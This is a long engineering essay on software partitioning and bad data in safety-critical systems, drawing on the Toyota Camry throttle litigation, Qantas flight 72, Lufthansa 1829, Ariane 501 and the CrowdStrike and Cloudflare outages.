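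Another option, suggested by Laarouchi and colleagues, is to run different versions of the less critical software on different operating systems and have the validation object compare their results. This catches errors that the versions do not share. If the versions all start from the same wrong cargo figure, they will compute the same wrong weight, and the comparison will not detect the error.

Rushby found this limit in a related design, the self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their answers differ. An automated search for ways a wrong answer could get through turned up four assumptions the design relies on. Two could fail only if two faults happened at once, which may be unlikely enough to accept. Rushby could eliminate a third by also comparing the processors' inputs. Comparing the processors cannot test the fourth assumption,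 that when both receive the same input, it is the correct one.

To find out whether data are true, someone has to compare them with the world. University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that Clark and Wilson treated a company's data as a model of something physical. If the records list 500 boxes, somebody can count them in the warehouse. Nobody can weigh an airliner in flight, but a checker could estimate its weight from its airspeed and the angle at which its wings meet the air. That estimate comes from different sensors and does not use the cargo figures, so it could expose the missing 40 tonnes, though it would probably be too rough to expose an error of one or two tonnes.

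### Freedom from interference in cars

In ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, the version of this idea is called freedom from interference. It means the absence of cascading failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. A cascading failure occurs when a failure in one component causes another to fail. Components are graded by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. D is the most demanding, whereas in aviation the most demanding level is A.

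*Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems*, an Electronic Design article by the operating-system developer Chris Hobbs, explains that the standard permits partitioning for reasons of cost, as in aviation. However, a component can cause a hazard by interfering with another at a higher level, the same level or even a lower one.

The standard sorts interference into three groups: memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information. The first two correspond roughly to spatial and temporal partitioning. The third covers communication faults. A message may be lost, repeated, delayed, corrupted, out of order, sent to the wrong place, or appear to come from the wrong sender. Different receivers may also get different versions of a message, or a component may block the channel.

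Engineers commonly protect messages by adding a sequence number, the sender's identity and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the contents. These let the receiver detect most errors introduced in transmission, but not errors in the data the sender supplied. If a weight function wrongly calculates 90 tonnes, it will attach a valid checksum to that figure, and the receiver will accept the message.

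Hobbs's list of types of interference includes a component sending incorrect data to another it cooperates with. This fits the standard's definition, since a wrong weight could make the flight-control function fail. A team using that definition should therefore count the incorrect 90-tonne weight in the running example as interference, and add a range check or an independent estimate to catch it.

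The definition helps less with the frozen estimate. A weight function that stops updating during a fuel dump, as its specification allows, has not failed, so there is no failure to cascade. The team could therefore show freedom from interference and still leave this hazard in place.

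## The Toyota engine-control dispute

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury found that defects in the engine software of a 2005 Toyota Camry had caused a fatal crash. The plaintiffs' experts in Bookout v. Toyota argued that the car's designers had put too little separation between critical tasks and placed safeguards where the faults they guarded against could disable them. Their theory is about what can go wrong without partitions, unlike the weight function in the running example, which shows a hazard that remains when partitions work. Engineers still disagree about whether their theory explains the crash.

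The accident happened in September 2007, as Jean Bookout was leaving a highway by a long exit ramp. According to the plaintiffs, the car accelerated by itself and braking did not stop it. The crash injured Bookout and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error. Its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and braked too late.

### Task X and the monitor chip

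A car's throttle valve controls engine power by limiting the air that enters the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical linkage between pedal and valve with sensors, a motor and a computer, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). The pedal and the valve each had two sensors, so the computer could compare their readings.

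Michael Barr led the plaintiffs' review of the source code, which took about 18 months. His slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, described the software on the computer's main processor. It consisted of 24 tasks that took turns running. One of them, which Barr called Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open every 8 milliseconds and stored the result in memory as a throttle command. A separate motor control task read the command and moved the throttle valve.

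Task X also ran the cruise control, most of the fail-safes, and the code that recorded most faults for a mechanic to read later. In *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a mailing-list post based on Barr's testimony, Peter Ladkin (2013) identified this combination of control and safety functions in one task as a problem.

A second chip, the monitor chip, ran its own software to check the main processor and also handled the inputs. Philip Koopman's *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) explains that a single converter on this chip turned the voltages from both pedal sensors into numbers for both processors. A fault in the converter could therefore give the main processor wrong readings from both sensors. Koopman, who co-authored the experiment on vehicle safety goals described earlier, testified for the plaintiffs but had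 not seen the source code.

### From a corrupted bit to an open throttle

The plaintiffs' theory runs as follows:

1. The operating system keeps a table with one bit for each task, showing whether the task should run. Radiation flips Task X's bit, or a software bug overwrites it.
2. The operating system stops running Task X, while the other tasks carry on.
3. The throttle command stays at its last value, or further corruption changes it. The motor control task keeps obeying it, and the engine still gets fuel and ignition.
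4. The fail-safes inside Task X stop with it, and those outside do not step in.
5. The driver pumps the brakes, which uses up the vacuum that assists them. Koopman cites government tests in which holding a car against a wide-open throttle then took an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal, compared with 15 to 44 pounds when there was vacuum.

Barr described several ways the corruption could start. The 2005 car's memory had no error-correcting hardware to repair a flipped bit. The stack, where running functions keep temporary data, could fill 94% of its 4,096 bytes, and some functions could call themselves repeatedly, which would use still more. The operating system's data lay just beyond the stack, so an overflow could overwrite the table.

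Toyota had several layers of safeguards. The table gives Barr's account of why each might not respond if Task X stopped.

| Safeguard | Where it ran | Why it might not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate copies of important variables | Main processor | Toyota had not duplicated the throttle command or the operating system's table |
| Five fail-safe modes | Task X | They stopped with the task |
| Watchdog timer, which restarts the processor unless software keeps resetting it | Hardware on the computer | A timer routine kept resetting it whether or not Task X was running |
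| Three "system guards" | Monitor chip | They could not tell what the driver wanted without Task X |
| Brake echo check | Monitor chip | It acted only after the driver pressed or fully released the brake |

In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman defined a fault containment region as a part of the computer that keeps its own faults in and other faults out. He told the jury that Toyota's two chips formed a single region because they shared a converter and had no good isolation. He also objected that fail-safes ran on the processors they were supposed to check, since a processor that has already produced an error may also get the check wrong.

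Koopman wanted two regions, each with its own inputs. Each would read one pedal sensor and compare its reading with the other's. They would keep running if the readings were 15 and 16 degrees, but shut down or restart if they were 16 and 30 degrees.

He described the boundary around a region as a moat that good data can cross and faults cannot. In his design, though, a comparison between the two sides catches bad data, and it works only because each side reads its own sensor.

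His claim that the two chips formed one region also needs some qualification. When engineers stopped Task X in test cars, the monitor chip kept running, and its brake echo check worked once the driver moved the brake pedal in the right way. But the main processor's fault left most of the chip's checks without the information they needed.

### What the vehicle tests showed

Engineers working for the plaintiffs stopped tasks in Camrys to see how the cars would respond. According to Barr's list, 15 of the 24 tasks could stop without any safeguard detecting it in at least one test. The watchdog detected only one. But stopping most of the 15 would not have opened the throttle. Eight of them, for example, each only turned the spark on or off in one of the four cylinders.

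Two tests of Task X mattered more. In one, the cruise control was bringing the car back up to 68 miles per hour when the engineers stopped the task. The car accelerated past 68 to more than 90 because Task X was no longer running to detect that the car had reached its set speed. No safeguard acted for 30 seconds, until the driver pressed the brake. In the other, the driver was pressing both pedals at about 45 miles per hour when the task stopped. The throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds, and the brake echo check closed it only after the driver fully released the brake.

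These tests show that stopping one task could cause unintended acceleration in this model of car, and that a driver already pressing the brake might have to release it for the throttle to close. They do not show how often Task X would stop by itself, because the engineers introduced the fault.

Koopman estimated how common dangerous hardware faults would be by assuming one fault per chip every 100,000 hours, 2% of them dangerous. One model year's 430,000 Camrys, each driven for an hour a day, would run for about 157 million hours a year and have about 31 dangerous faults. That figure covers dangerous faults of every kind, not only those that open the throttle. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration from all causes at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or roughly four a year for the same cars. Koopman's estimate is a good reason to design for memory faults, but it is little help in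 judging how likely this particular fault was.

### What NASA found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had been investigating complaints of unintended acceleration for more than 40 years, according to the National Academies Press's *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. Many of those complaints therefore predate electronic throttles. In 2010, NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether Toyota's electronics could be a cause.

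NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path that could open the throttle without the driver's input, and found none. Its engineers modelled the critical functions, ran tests on benchtop simulators, and examined six cars they had bought from owners who had complained. They found that complaints across Toyota's models did not increase when the company introduced the electronic throttle, but did increase when the problem received publicity.

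They also described a hypothetical malfunction nearly the same as the one the plaintiffs would later allege, in which the main processor would open the throttle, keep fuel and ignition working, and leave no fault code. In a second scenario, two electrical faults together imitated a pressed pedal. NASA found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal, had partly short-circuited the outputs of the two pedal sensors in one complainant's car. A specific second fault would still have been needed to open the throttle.

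Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." That went further than NASA's study. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's press release, Michael Kirsch, one of the study's leaders, said only that NASA had found no evidence of such a cause. NASA's report also cautioned that the lack of proof did not mean electronics could not cause the acceleration.

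The plaintiffs' experts said NASA had worked with incomplete and partly wrong information. According to Koopman, NASA did not analyse the monitor chip's software, and it credited the 2005 car with error-correcting memory that the car did not have, apparently because Toyota had said it did. According to Barr, Toyota told NASA that the stack was at most 41% full. NASA also reported that the software protected throttle variables by keeping several copies, but Barr found only one copy of the throttle command.

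NASA noted a safeguard that cut fuel to limit engine speed to 2,500 revolutions per minute if either pedal sensor showed that the driver had released the accelerator. It counted this fuel cut as a defence because the cut worked independently of the throttle valve's position. But Barr found that the fuel cut ran in Task X, the same task that controlled the valve.

### The verdict and Cummings's critique

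At trial, Toyota's software expert argued that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. The jury disagreed, awarding $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's estate and finding that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" (Barr, 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*). Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could consider punitive damages.

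Toyota continued to deny that its throttle system was flawed. It had agreed to a $1.6 billion settlement in 2012 over owners' economic losses, but denied the claims. The $1.2 billion it paid in 2014 to resolve a criminal investigation concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

In *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (2017), the software engineer David Cummings argues that the jury was wrong and cites a detailed critique he had published in an IEEE magazine. In a 2010 newspaper column, *Haven't found that software glitch, Toyota?*, however, he had urged the company to keep looking for a software fault. Several carmakers hired his company after he had reviewed the trial material.

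His critique asks where Bookout's foot was when Task X supposedly stopped:

- On the accelerator: when she moved to the brake, the brake echo check would have returned the throttle to idle about 200 milliseconds later.
- On the brake: she would already have released the accelerator, so Task X would have set the throttle to idle before it stopped.
- On neither pedal: Task X would again have set the throttle to idle, unless it stopped within a few milliseconds of her releasing the accelerator.

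In each case, Bookout should have been able to stop the car. She had already braked to leave the highway, and according to Barr the acceleration began on the ramp, so the throttle was probably at idle by then. For the throttle to stay open after she pressed the brake, the echo check would also have had to fail. Barr testified that the check was unreliable, but it worked as designed in every test he discussed.

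In Barr's alternative theory, a second corruption changed the throttle command to a large value. This fits the crash better. If Bookout was already braking when Task X stopped and never fully lifted her foot, the echo check would not have acted. Barr noted that many people who pump the brakes do not release them fully. But the theory requires corruption in two particular places. While Task X was running, it would replace a bad throttle command within about 8 milliseconds, so the command had to change at almost the same moment as the task stopped, or afterwards.

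Barr argued that one fault could damage several places in memory. Cummings answers that Barr identified no bug that had corrupted either of the two places at issue and gave no reason why one fault should corrupt both. The vehicle tests do not supply the missing evidence, because neither reproduced the conditions of the crash. Bookout was not using cruise control, and Barr's theory assumed that she had not pressed the wrong pedal.

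This is a serious objection to the plaintiffs' account of the crash, but it does not rebut the tests. A rare sequence of faults could be the best explanation of a rare accident if the alternatives were less likely. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how likely the double corruption was, or how likely this driver was to press the wrong pedal on the ramp.

Cummings also defends the quality of Toyota's code. Koopman had told the jury that its roughly 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can read or change, showed poor quality. Cummings found 68 global variables in 8,552 lines of code from one of Koopman's own academic projects. At that rate, a million lines would have about 8,000, close to Toyota's total if its program had a million lines, as the testimony assumed. But NASA counted about 280,000 lines, which would give Toyota's code more than four times as many global variables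 per line as Koopman's, although the two line counts may treat comments differently.

The number of global variables is a poor measure of isolation. Declaring a variable private makes the compiler reject other code that refers to it by name, but does not stop a stray write from overwriting the variable while the program is running.

Later opinion remains divided. Cummings reported that NHTSA apparently agreed with his assessment of the causation theory, but *Not To Pick On Toyota* (DSHR's Blog, 2019) recommended Koopman's case study as an extraordinarily valuable account of the risks of such software.

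### What the crashed car could not show

Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. Restarting the car would clear the fault from memory, and Task X recorded most of the fault codes. The lack of a code is therefore consistent with either Task X stopping or the driver pressing the wrong pedal.

The plaintiffs inferred a software fault from other evidence. The car left about 150 feet of skid marks, and an expert calculated that it would have stopped sooner with the throttle closed. There was testimony that Bookout was alert and braking, and inspections found no mechanical problem or trapped floor mat. If that evidence is right, the throttle was open while Bookout was braking. The evidence does not show that Task X had stopped, because a driver pressing both pedals could have left the same marks.

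A contributor to Ladkin's mailing list claimed that the car's crash recorder showed the accelerator pressed and the brake not pressed. He gave no source, and Ladkin asked for one. Ladkin also pointed out how hard it would be for Toyota to prove that defects in its code had not been active during the crash.

A federal court faced a similar gap that same month, in a case about another 2005 Camry. According to midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing* (2013), the judge excluded testimony about a specific "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not. He still let a jury decide whether the design was defective, because Georgia law did not require the plaintiff to identify one precise defect.

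### Isolation and the shared safeguards

If the plaintiffs' theory is right, stronger isolation would have helped, because memory protection could have stopped a faulty task from overwriting the operating system's table or the throttle command. It would not have stopped radiation from flipping a bit. Handling bit flips requires error-correcting memory or an independent processor that can detect their effects.

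Putting Task X and the motor control task in separate partitions would not have closed the throttle either. The motor control task would still have needed a command from Task X and would have kept reading the last one, just as the flight-control function would keep reading an old weight if the weight function got stuck in a loop. Checking the command's age in the motor control task would have worked whatever had stopped Task X. Task X normally renewed the command every 8 milliseconds, so the designers could have made the throttle close after, say, six missed updates, or about a twentieth of a second.

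The safeguards needed to run separately from Task X and to work without its data. Moving the fail-safes to the monitor chip would have kept them running, but the system guards were already on that chip and still had no way to determine what the driver wanted. Barr proposed a check that did not depend on Task X. It would restart the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said that the monitor chip already had the inputs and spare capacity for this check, so it would have added nothing to the cost of each car.

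Toyota later added a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. According to Koopman, the override ran in Task X in the 2010 Camry.

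## When a highly assured component acts on bad data

The plaintiffs in the Toyota case blamed faults that spread because tasks were poorly separated. On a Qantas Airbus A330 in 2008, the separation was about as good as engineers can make it. The sensor units and flight control computers were separate boxes connected by data lines, the arrangement that partitions should imitate under Rushby's Gold Standard. The flight control software met the most demanding assurance level of its day. But one sensor unit sent wrong values over the intended data line, the computers responded as specified, and the aircraft pitched down hard enough to throw people against the ceiling.

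In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson gives an example of a wrong process model that almost exactly matches what happened to the A330. In the example, software treats an aircraft in normal flight as stalled and endangers it with a stall-recovery manoeuvre.

### Four kinds of bad data

Bad data can be missing, late, out of range, or plausible but false. The table applies each case to the weight function from the running example, on an aircraft that actually weighs 190 tonnes.

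| Kind | What the flight-control function receives | What it needs to detect the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nothing | A timer |
| Late | The weight from ten minutes ago | A trustworthy time stamp, and a limit on how old a weight may be |
| Out of range | 900 tonnes | The limits of what the aircraft can weigh |
| Plausible but false | 150 tonnes | Some other evidence of the weight |

The flight-control function can detect a missing, late or out-of-range weight by itself, but it needs outside evidence to detect a wrong weight that is plausible, such as the 150 tonnes in the earlier missing-cargo example.

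A sudden jump is an intermediate case. The receiver can compare the new value with the previous one and reject it, but not indefinitely, because the jump may be real. The designers have to decide how long the receiver should wait before accepting the new value and what it should use in the meantime. The A330's designers made a mistake in this part.

### Qantas flight 72

Flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) gives this sequence, here in local time:

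| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:40:26 | One of three air data inertial reference units, which measure the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude, starts sending brief wrong values, or spikes |
| 12:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects, and the captain flies by hand amid false stall and overspeed warnings |
| 12:42:27 | The nose drops to 8.4° below the horizon, and for about two seconds the captain's stick has no effect |
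| 12:45:08 | The nose drops again, to 3.5° below the horizon |
| 13:32 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The aircraft lost only 690 feet in the first dive, but it pitched down so abruptly that almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened.

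The spikes that mattered were in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight control computers push the nose down when they receive a high reading. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three units' values to exclude a single wrong one. They could not do this safely with the angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the middle value wrong too.

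Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three to find errors. Spikes got through the comparison as follows:

1. Unit 1 reported an angle of 50.6° when the real angle was about 2.3°. The computers detected the disagreement, ignored the new reading and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in less than a second. If it had lasted longer, the computers would have rejected unit 1 for the rest of the flight.
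3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2. They did not compare this average with sensor 3 or limit how far it could jump.
4. Unit 1 happened to be sending another spike at that moment. The average was (50.6 + 2.3) / 2, or about 26°.
5. The computers moved the elevators 10° in the nose-down direction, close to the most they could command for this purpose.

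A single spike did no harm, and neither did most combinations of spikes. To cause harm, a second spike had to be present 1.2 seconds after the first began. A bigger spike would have done less damage. A spike of about 58° would have pushed the average above 30°, and the computers would then have switched to a simpler mode without one of the two functions that pushed the nose down.

The A330 had plenty of redundancy. Each flight control computer contained two channels that checked each other. Different teams wrote the two channels' software, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels followed the 1.2-second rule. The channels sampled the sensors at slightly different moments and so calculated different elevator positions. This disagreement made the first computer hand over control of the elevators, but the dive had already begun. More disagreements during the second dive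 put the system into the simpler mode, which would have made further dives of the same size unlikely.

The sensor unit had its own checks too. It marked its inertial data as invalid but sent its air data, including the angle of attack, marked as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another after its range tests had run. Most of the spikes would have passed those tests anyway. The ATSB never found out what triggered the fault. It knew of three occurrences in 128 million hours of operation.

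The same model of unit sometimes had a fault called "dozing", in which it stopped sending data for the rest of the flight. ATSB's interim report *In-flight upset* (2009) noted that losing one unit's data does not normally matter, because the aircraft has two more units. A unit that stopped sending data was therefore much less dangerous than one that kept sending mostly correct data with occasional errors.

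### How the flaw got into the design

Airbus started with the smaller A320's method, which had no 1.2-second rule. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the method to prevent this. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old reading, so it made the computers take a new one at the end of that time.

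Airbus then reviewed and tested the new method, considering both steadily drifting readings and spikes from a single unit. It concluded that no fault in one unit could cause a dive. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the unit could fail, so Airbus had no particular reason to test two spikes a fixed time apart. The ATSB thought that systematically examining how the method moved between its modes would probably have exposed the flaw, and that this would be practical for a small change like this one, though not for the whole system.

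There had been one earlier chance to notice the fault, in September 2006, when the same unit on the same aircraft sent spikes for about half an hour. The spikes did not affect the aircraft's path, the crew switched the unit off, and it passed its tests on the ground. The ATSB found there were good reasons not to investigate further at the time, since faults in one of several redundant units are common.

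The ATSB knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. That is a rate of 0.36 per 10 million hours, within the limit of one per 10 million for an effect classed as hazardous. The ATSB chose that class because the flaw was very unlikely to cause a crash. However, one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the true rate had been at the limit, there would still have been a 23% chance of seeing no more than one dive. Airbus had set a stricter target of one per billion hours, and at that rate the chance of seeing even one dive would have been about 3%.

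Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed signs of the fault. According to the ATSB, Airbus's redesigned software no longer holds an old value for 1.2 seconds. It compares the three sensors in additional ways and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if that unit's readings oscillate. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

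### Two wrong sensors that agreed

In its safety assessment for the A330, Airbus had identified one way false readings could cause a dive that the crew could not counteract. Two units would have to send wrong angles at the same time, which Airbus calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus had identified the same scenario for the A320, and in November 2014 it happened to a Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320, on flight 1829 from Bilbao to Munich.

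According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, sensors 1 and 2 froze in place about eight minutes after take-off. They kept reporting roughly 4.5°, which was about right when they froze. The aircraft climbed without trouble for several more minutes. But the angle at which the computers intervene to prevent a stall decreases as an aircraft flies faster, and it eventually fell to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute.

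The commander took over after about 45 seconds and pulled the stick all the way back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet, but he had to keep pulling to hold it there.

Sensor 3 still worked, but the computers ignored it at first because they used only sensors 1 and 2 as long as both passed the comparison. About a minute after the nose dropped, sensor 3's reading differed from the other two by more than the permitted amount, and the computers rejected it. A vote among three sensors cannot determine whether the one that differs from the other two is right or wrong.

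The crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. The crew first switched off unit 3, which was giving correct data, and this made no difference. Then a technician suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers no longer had two units they accepted, so they dropped the stall protection and the aircraft flew normally. By then, the crew had been holding the nose up for almost an hour, but nobody was hurt.

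On Qantas 72, the computers could have detected the bad sensor by comparing it with the two good ones at the right moment, but on the Lufthansa flight, more frequent comparisons would only have made them reject the good sensor sooner. Airbus's calculation for the A330 relied on the failure rates of the sensor units. However, cold and moisture can affect two sensors at once, especially if they are the same type, and all three on the Lufthansa A321 had the same part number.

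Angle-of-attack sensors had also stuck on an A320 near Perpignan, France, in 2008. Flight Safety Foundation reports that water from a rinse three days earlier froze inside sensors 1 and 2. Those stuck readings had the opposite effect, staying too low to trigger the protection when the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to test it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. After the Lufthansa incident, European regulators ordered an emergency procedure for crews and then, in EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family.

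### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to a number too large for the memory allotted to it (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup, with identical hardware and software. The main computer used their data to steer the engine nozzles. The two units had the same flaw:

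1. Each unit ran a function that aligned it before launch. The function served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because the earlier Ariane 4 had needed that.
2. The function converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and the value exceeded the limit.
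3. The software treated this as an error. Its specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed within 72 milliseconds.
4. The active unit put a diagnostic pattern on the data line, and the main computer read it as flight data.
5. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered so sharply that the air tore its boosters loose, which triggered its self-destruct system.

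The main computer ran the intended steering program. It could detect that a unit had failed and was designed to switch to the other one, but that one had already failed.

The engineers found seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That may well have been true on Ariane 4. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the assumption.

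A complete test would have exposed the problem. The engineers ran many simulated flights with real equipment but replaced the inertial units with software models. Lions accepted their technical reasons, but saw a definite risk in assuming that a critical unit was sound because it had passed its own tests or worked on an earlier rocket.

Isolation could have saved this rocket. If an error in the alignment function had stopped only that function, the rest of the unit would have continued to measure the rocket's movement correctly. The board recommended confining errors in this way. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* also includes a rule that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending "best-effort data". That rule suits a rocket, which cannot do without a measure of its orientation, but it would be risky for the A330, where a unit that sent nothing was safer than one that sent incorrect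 data.

### Two files that stopped computers around the world

Large computing services have failed in similar ways. Their engineers carefully review and test changes to important programs, but let those programs read data files that change much more often.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file contained rules for recognising attacks. The format of the rules allowed for 21 pieces of information about each event, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read the missing item, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed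 Windows.

CrowdStrike had checked the file with a program called the Content Validator, which also assumed there would be 21 inputs. The company's earlier tests had used rules that accepted anything in the 21st place. Falcon did not check the length of the list before reading from it, and CrowdStrike did not try the file on a small group of customers first.

Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can monitor the whole computer, start early and resist tampering, but a crash there stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike uses the files to respond to new attacks quickly, without releasing new kernel software each time. Customers could stay on an older, better-tested version of Falcon, but they still received the new file. Under Biba's strict policy, the kernel software could not have read a file made with less care than the software.

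Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a comparable outage on 18 November 2025, which its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), described in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. Cloudflare's main traffic-handling program scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using a list of features that another system regenerates from a database every five minutes. A change to the database's permissions made the query that generates the list return duplicate entries, and the list more than doubled in size.

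The program had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. It detected that the new feature list was too long, but the programmers had written no way for it to continue, so it crashed. Many websites returned errors for about three hours. The list reached the main program because every request needed a score before going further, and Cloudflare updated the list often to keep up with changing bots.

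Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which did not crash when it received the same bad file. Instead, it gave every request a score of zero, a plausible but false result that marks a request as coming from a bot. Customers who blocked bots would therefore have turned away real visitors.

### Whether these are just cases of poor input validation

A sceptic could say that isolation works well enough as long as each important component rejects bad data, and that all these programs should have checked their inputs better.

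The sceptic is mostly right about CrowdStrike. Comparing two numbers would have prevented the crash, and the company added such a check within a week. Cloudflare's program did make the necessary comparison, but it lacked a safe response, such as continuing with the previous list. Both companies had trusted the files because they came from their own systems. Cloudflare has since said that it will treat such files as warily as files from users.

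Ariane is a harder case for the sceptic. The value that overflowed reflected the rocket's real speed, so a check that rejected it as impossible would have rejected good data. The main computer could have detected the diagnostic pattern and not used it for steering. That might have prevented the sudden swerve, but neither unit would have supplied the rocket's orientation.

On Qantas 72, the computers already validated the data extensively, and the flaw was in the validation. The ATSB lists several additions that would have helped in hindsight, including range checks, limits on how fast a reading could change, and a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. It adds that designers must also avoid needless complexity and new errors, so they include such features only when they have identified a need. A simple check might still have missed some bad data. A rule rejecting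 any angle of attack above 30° would have caught the spikes of 50.6° but not those of 16.9°.

Someone could have written a suitable check for each of these cases, but they would have needed to know something about the other side of the boundary, such as how many inputs Falcon's code supplied, how fast Ariane 5 would fly, or how a faulty sensor unit might behave. A partition does not provide that knowledge, and it can make its absence easier to overlook if each team works only from its own specification.

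The Lufthansa flight is the hardest case to blame on poor validation. The frozen readings were in range, did not jump, and agreed with each other. The computers could have checked for readings that stayed constant for too long, although the check would need to allow for steady readings in smooth flight. They could also have estimated the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed and weight, but then the stall protection would have depended on the source of the weight data.

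## Shared variables whose meaning differs between components

On the Lufthansa flight, the computers acted on false readings. A component can also act wrongly on true data if its designers and the sender's designers meant different things by the same variable name.

### Four meanings of "flaps extended"

Flaps are panels on the wings that extend to give more lift at low speed. The pilot sets them with a lever that has a notch for each position, starting with "up" and "1".

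Fleming and Leveson take their main example from a 2008 paper by Bartley and Lingberg. A flap controller sends other functions a two-bit code: 01 for "flaps extended", 10 for "not extended" and 00 for invalid data. "Extended" could mean any of four things:

- The flaps on both wings have reached position 1 or beyond.
- The flaps on both wings have left the "up" position.
- The lever is at position 1 or beyond.
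- The lever has left the "up" position.

The flaps leave "up" almost as soon as they start moving, but they may take 5 to 10 seconds to reach position 1. The positions of the lever and the flaps can differ for much longer if the hydraulics fail, because the pilot can still move the lever but the flaps stay where they are.

Two functions use the code. One controls the thrust reversers, which redirect air from the engines to slow the aircraft after landing. This air can damage flaps that are even partly extended, so the reverser controller must immediately detect when they leave "up". The other is the cockpit display, which shows the crew when the flaps have finished extending.

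| Flaps | Code if "extended" means "not up" | Code if it means "at 1 or beyond" | What the reverser controller needs | What the display needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Not extended | Not extended | Not extended | Not extended |
| Moving from up to 1 | Extended | Not extended | Extended | Not extended |
| At 1 or beyond | Extended | Extended | Extended | Extended |

Under either definition, one of the two functions gets the wrong value while the flaps are moving. Fleming and Leveson point out that the reverser controller and the display are coupled indirectly, because both depend on the same variable. An engineer tracing the connections between them might conclude that they are independent, since they exchange no data.

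The example contains another mismatch, which Fleming and Leveson do not mention. The definitions based on flap position refer to the trailing-edge flaps, at the back of the wing, but the reversed air could damage the leading-edge flaps, at the front.

### How an unchanged document hides a change

Suppose the flap controller originally reports "extended" when the flaps reach position 1, and the display's developers rely on that. Late in development, the flap team finds a problem and solves it by reading the lever instead. The display then becomes unsafe as follows:

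1. The flap team changes only its own software. The code 01 still stands for "extended", in the same place in the same message.
2. The interface control document, the agreed specification of the signals that pass between components, needs no revision. The flap team takes this to mean that the change cannot affect anyone else, and does not tell the display's developers.
3. On a later flight, the hydraulics fail. The pilot moves the lever to 1 before landing, and the flaps stay up.
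4. The controller sends 01, which is correct under the new definition.
5. The display shows extended flaps, and the crew slows down to a speed at which the wings need them.

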